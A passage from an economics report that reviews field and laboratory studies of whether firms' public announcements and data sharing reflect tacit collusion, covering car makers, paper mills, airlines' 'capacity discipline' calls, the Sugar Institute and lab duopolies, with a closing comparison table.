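Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Tacit collusion and voluntary disclosure*, interpret the monthly forecasts of GM, Ford and Chrysler as a sign of tacit collusion. In their model, firms disclose their plans to collude when demand is low, because cheating is then less profitable. They find that the forecasts became more frequent, more accurate and longer-range when demand fell or when the firms cared more about long-term profit.

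The first of these findings can arise without collusion, since competing firms also gain by publishing bad news about demand. The link with long-term profit is harder to explain without collusion, because patience matters only if firms expect their behaviour today to affect how rivals respond later.

### Paper mills that firms never built

A firm's plan to build a mill is more clearly information about that firm. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied announced capacity expansions in eleven North American industries. They estimated how the odds that a firm would later abandon a project depended on the project, market growth and what rivals announced afterwards.

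Christensen and Caves estimate that each unexpected project rivals announced in the following year raised a firm's odds of abandoning its own project by about 25%, or by about 63% counting only projects in the same region. So rivals' announcements discouraged investment here, whereas they encouraged production in the car industry.

This result looks more like strategic substitution, in which a firm that expects its rival to build a mill has less reason to build its own. Shared news about demand would produce the opposite pattern, since we would expect firms to abandon more projects and rivals to announce fewer when demand weakens.

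If announcing projects deters rivals, firms have a reason to exaggerate their plans, as in Corona and Nan's model. Firms with small market shares announced more than their share of projects and abandoned more of them, which would be consistent with exaggeration. But small firms also more often planned entirely new mills, which are riskier than adding a machine to an existing mill, and that could explain the abandonments.

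Christensen and Caves also tested whether firms that had completed earlier projects were more likely to complete the next one. None of their six measures of reputation had a statistically significant effect. This gives little support to the idea that concern for reputation keeps firms honest in their announcements, but the records begin in 1977, so Christensen and Caves could not see firms' earlier history.

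They also looked for a form of collusion in which firms that meet in several markets trade market shares, each expanding where it is more efficient and letting its rival expand elsewhere. They found no sign of this.

The main limitation is that rivals' announcements led firms to abandon projects only in the less concentrated industries, whereas the theory in this report is about markets with few sellers.

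### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

US public companies hold quarterly conference calls in which executives discuss results with analysts and reporters. In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) tested an allegation from several lawsuits that legacy carriers (large, established airlines such as American, Delta and United) used these calls to agree to offer fewer seats.

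The researchers collected 520 transcripts of calls that 11 airlines held between 2002 and 2016 and identified those in which executives talked about "capacity discipline" or the same idea in other words. Legacy carriers did so in 41% of their calls and Southwest in 7%. They then compared the calls with the number of seats each airline offered each month on each route, defined as a pair of airports.

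Airlines offered 2.0% fewer seats on routes served by at least two legacy carriers when all of those carriers had talked about capacity discipline in their latest earnings calls. The reduction was 1.5% with stricter controls for which airlines served the route. Under the same condition, total seats fell by 1.7% and fares rose by about 0.6%, though both estimates are only borderline statistically significant.

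Aryal and colleagues find that an airline did not cut seats when it was the only one talking or when it had a route to itself. This is evidence against one innocent explanation, that executives were simply telling investors about cuts they had already decided to make, because an airline would then have cut seats in both cases. When only one legacy carrier on a route had talked, it offered 1.7% more seats, which none of the explanations predicts.

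The other innocent explanation is shared news about demand. The researchers reject it partly because Clarke, Gal-Or and Li proved that firms have no incentive to share such news unless they intend to coordinate. This argument is weak because the theorem applies only to firms that commit to sharing or withholding news before they know their forecasts, and executives on a call already know theirs.

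They also test the explanation directly. If airlines were responding to one another's news, a carrier that had kept quiet should still cut its seats when all its legacy rivals on a route had talked. They find no such cut, but the explanation could still hold, since a carrier may have kept quiet because its own forecast was good. In the running example, if one firm announces a signal of −1 and the other has a signal of 1, the pooled estimate is zero and neither firm should cut its output. The estimated change in seats is also imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a cut of about 1.5% to a similar increase.

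Another feature of the method counts more strongly against shared news as the explanation. The regressions compare each airline's routes with one another within the same quarter, so a forecast of weak national demand that led an airline to cut seats everywhere would not affect the result. Since every airline can hear every call, shared national news should also affect routes whether or not all the carriers there had talked. Regional news could still produce the pattern.

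The low-cost airlines are a problem for the collusion explanation, because under quantity competition a firm outside a cartel should expand when the members cut back. On routes they shared with legacy carriers, low-cost airlines cut seats by 3.4% after the legacy carriers talked, while the legacy carriers cut them by 2.0%. With the stricter controls, the low-cost airlines cut by 2.2% and the legacy carriers on those routes did not cut at all. The low-cost airlines may have been taking part in the collusion, since the lawsuits accused Southwest too, or all the airlines may have been reacting to weaker demand on those routes.

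The result also depends on how one defines a route. The effect disappears if a route is a pair of cities instead of a pair of airports, but returns when the researchers exclude New York and Washington, which have three airports each. In another check, the researchers add the next month's talk to the regression. Next month's talk should have no effect on this month's seats, but they find a small positive effect that is statistically significant. Such a result is normally a sign that talk may itself depend on capacity, though the researchers regard it as reassuring.

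Aryal and colleagues conclude that the data are consistent with the alleged coordination, but caution against treating the estimates as proof of collusion. That seems right, because their tests make it unlikely that the executives were only informing investors but are less decisive in ruling out shared news about demand.

### How the sugar refiners shared figures

The Sugar Institute, the trade association of American cane sugar refiners from 1928 to 1936, collected figures on past activity instead of plans. Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, studied how it persuaded competing firms to report their figures. They relied mainly on notes that Louis Place, a vice president of one refiner, wrote for about six colleagues in 1929 and 1930, and on testimony from the government's antitrust case.

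Refiners sent their production and delivery figures to the institute, whose staff returned only the totals. A refiner could compare its own deliveries with the total, and if its share fell, it could suspect that a rival was secretly cutting prices. Secret cuts broke the institute's first rule, which required members to sell at publicly announced prices. The institute never fixed prices or set production quotas.

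The largest refiners were the least willing to share information, especially about sales, and members exchanged sales figures only briefly. Clarke's model would predict this reluctance if the largest firms also had the best information. According to Genesove and Mullin, later proposals for a successor organisation gave the larger firms more votes and the central staff more discretion.

Members sometimes withheld figures, but Genesove and Mullin found almost no sign that they falsified them, except in reports of contracts that refiners had not yet delivered. The institute could have audited its members but never did. A false report was still risky, because rivals also heard from brokers and customers and could observe purchases of raw sugar. Refiners needed about 107 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined sugar, and this ratio hardly changed for decades, so rivals could estimate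 a firm's output from its purchases. Firms cannot check a rival's private forecast of demand in this way.

Within a year, the institute had doubled the industry's Lerner index, the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of price. Honest sharing of news about demand would not have this effect. Genesove and Mullin therefore find collusion the most convincing explanation, though they think better planning may also have contributed. Several refiners testified that they had joined partly to get reliable statistics, and Place used the figures to judge his own firm's performance. This testimony deserves some caution because the refiners were defending themselves in an antitrust case.

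The main weakness of this evidence is that the institute standardised contracts and banned secret discounts as well as circulating figures, so we cannot tell how much of the increase in margins came from sharing information. Associations like this did not always raise margins. Doyle and Snyder cite a 1988 study by Donald Alexander, which found that the hardwood association the Supreme Court condemned in 1921 had no measurable effect on margins.

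### Laboratory duopolies

In a laboratory, researchers can control who shares information and compare the results. Cason and Mason (1999), in *Information Sharing and Tacit Collusion in Laboratory Duopoly Markets*, ran 45 markets in which pairs of sellers repeatedly chose their outputs under uncertain demand. In some markets the sellers could choose whether to share what they knew, and in control markets the researchers required them to share or conceal it.

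Sellers generally chose to share information, and sharing did not substantially increase collusion. Output fell in some states of demand after they shared, as it would under collusion, but it was similar in the control markets. Some sellers appeared to conceal information to punish rivals that would not collude.

Cason and Mason think the sellers probably shared because they disliked risk, and the running example makes this plausible. If firm 1 announces its signal and firm 2 does not, firm 1 earns 0.024 (0.2%) less on average than if both were silent. But the standard deviation of its profit falls from 2.76 to 2.58, because firm 2 produces more when demand looks strong and less when it looks weak, which steadies the price. Even a slightly cautious seller might accept the lower average profit in return for less variation. Large companies with many shareholders have less reason to be cautious,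 so they may be less willing to share than the sellers in the experiment.

*Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) reports a more recent experiment comparing kinds of communication between firms that could collude by dividing a market. When subjects could discuss their plans once, they divided the market almost perfectly, even though their promises were not binding. When they exchanged detailed information about recent behaviour, prices rose only slightly. This supports the legal distinction between facts about the market and statements about future conduct, and makes talk of "capacity discipline" look more worrying than an exchange of past figures. But the experiment tested only market division, and sharing demand forecasts may affect behaviour differently.

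### Direction, size and average output

| Study | Response to rivals | Size | Effect on average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle and Snyder, cars | Higher plans lead rivals to produce more | 86 more Ford cars per 1,000 in GM's plan | Unknown |
| Christensen and Caves, paper | New projects lead rivals to abandon theirs | Odds of abandonment up by 25% per project | Unknown |
| Aryal and colleagues, airlines | Seats fall when all legacy carriers on a route talk | 2.0% fewer seats per airline | Total seats on the route fall by 1.7% |
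| Genesove and Mullin, sugar | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown, but margins doubled |
| Cason and Mason, laboratory | Sellers mostly share | Not comparable | Similar with and without sharing |

The studies of the car and paper industries give the best evidence on the direction of rivals' responses. The directions are opposite, which makes sense if a monthly production plan gives rivals information mostly about demand and a new mill gives them information mostly about its owner. We cannot compare average output with and without announcements in either industry, so neither study can detect a cartel that has always existed.

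The airline study does make such a comparison, between routes where all the legacy carriers had talked and routes where they had not, but the effect is small. In the running example, a two-firm cartel produces 25% less than two competing firms, so a fall of 1.7% is less than a tenth of the reduction under full collusion. If the airlines were colluding, the calls added only a little to whatever restraint they already had.

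In field studies, researchers could not see firms' private beliefs about demand, so they had to infer shared news from the firms' behavior. That makes it hard to test whether shared news explains correlated output. Experimenters can see every signal in laboratory markets, where sharing information about demand had little effect on average output.
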